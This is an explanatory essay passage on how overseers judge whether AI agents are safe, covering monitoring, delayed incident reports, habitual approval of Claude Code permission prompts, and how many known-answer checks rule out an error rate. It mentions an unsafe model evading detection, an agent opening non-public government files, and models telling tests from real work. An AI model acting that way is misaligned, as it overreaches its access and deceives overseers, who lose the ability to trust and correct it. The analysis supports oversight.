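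METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, and said it might worry more if later models showed much less of it. Suppose a safe model has a 90% chance of getting through a month of monitoring without an incident, and an unsafe one has a 30% chance. A clean month then triples the odds that the model is safe. But if an unsafe model has learned to avoid detection and also stays clean 90% of the time, a clean month doesn't change the odds. An overseer who overlooks this possibility will still grow more confident that the model is safe with every clean month.

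### From June to August

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The company learned of it in August, so anyone there who reviewed the agents' June conduct in July would not have known about the incident.

A recent month without bad news is weaker evidence that AI agents are careful than an older one, because some incidents take time to come to light. Suppose reckless agents cause a serious incident in 10% of months and careful ones in 1%. If every incident came to light at once, a month without bad news would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.10, in favour of careful agents. If only half come to light within the month, the ratio is 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05. The overseer should therefore wait before giving the month its full weight, but the developer may release another model in the meantime, and any late news will be about the old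 one.

### Why experienced users approve more

How closely overseers watch a system also gives some indication of how much they trust it. In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, asked by default for permission before each action. Users could switch on automatic approval instead, and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows one instruction.

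Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent and move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention wouldn't interrupt more. But part of the rise occurs because users who approve everything in advance can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission, so they can stop it only by interrupting.

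Another possibility is that users approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check as the default on several of its subscription plans. The testers also had no work of their own at risk. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of habit, because a perfectly careful user would approve just as many requests if 97% were harmless. The falling detection rate is stronger evidence, though fifty harmless requests give a user some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

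Users may also approve more because the agent has improved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Better code from the agent could explain the drop, but so could people turning to other kinds of work, and Anthropic couldn't observe what happened to the code afterwards. Better models are unlikely to be the only cause, because the longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January instead of jumping with each new model.

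The figures could rise even if nobody changed their behavior. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If two thirds of the 80 stop using the agent and all of the 20 stay, 43% of the remaining users will approve automatically. Following the same people over time would rule out this explanation. To separate learning from habit, researchers would also need to ask users how often they expect the agent to make a mistake and compare their answers with how often it does. In the laboratory, people moved such estimates only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, but approval can rise without any change in the estimate.

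A user who approves everything sees less of what the agent does. If the agent's error rate rises to 5%, a user who checks every action will come across three errors in about 60 actions, but one who checks every tenth action will need about 600.

### Two hundred and ninety-nine correct answers

An overseer can avoid many of these problems by giving the AI some tasks whose answers she already knows. The results arrive at once and don't depend on customers, colleagues or luck in the market, but she needs a large number of such tasks.

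Suppose she wants to rule out an error rate of 1% or more. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time gets $n$ independent tasks in a row right with probability $0.99^n$. To exclude it at the 95% level, she needs that probability to be below 5%:

$$0.99^{n}<0.05,\qquad\text{so } n>\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

She therefore needs 299 consecutive correct answers, or 473 answers in total if one is wrong. With no errors, the number needed is about three divided by the error rate.

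| Error rate to exclude | Consecutive correct answers needed | Time at ten checks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 weeks |
| 5% | 59 | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 30 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Almost 6 years |

A good AI can easily fail. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 right. Even at 0.1%, it will make at least one error about a quarter of the time. An overseer who treated one error as proof that the AI was unfit would reject many that were good enough.

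Passing the test doesn't make the overseer 95% sure that the error rate is low, because her confidence also depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose the error rate is either 0.1% or 1%. A perfect run is about 15 times as likely at the lower rate, so it would raise her confidence in that rate from 50% to 94%, or from 10% to about 62%.

The answer key also has to be almost perfect. If 1% of its answers are wrong, an AI that never makes a mistake has a 5% chance of passing, the same as an AI with a 1% error rate marked against a perfect key. With tests as faulty as those in SWE-Bench Pro, the exercise would be hopeless.

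The result applies only to the kind of work she tested. Suppose the AI is wrong on 0.1% of routine tasks and 4% of unusual ones, and that 99% of the work is routine. Its overall error rate is then 0.14%, and it has about a two in three chance of passing. The 299 checks will include only about three unusual tasks. If the staff are impressed and give it more unusual tasks, until they make up half its work, its error rate will rise to about 2%, twice the rate she thought she had ruled out.

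The result also stops applying when the model is replaced. The old record may still be useful as a prior, because versions from the same company probably resemble each other, but it no longer rules anything out. An overseer who makes ten checks a week will never reach 299 on any one version if her AI changes every three months. She could save the tasks and run them all on each new version in a day, but this works only if the answers stay out of its training data and it can't tell a check from real work.
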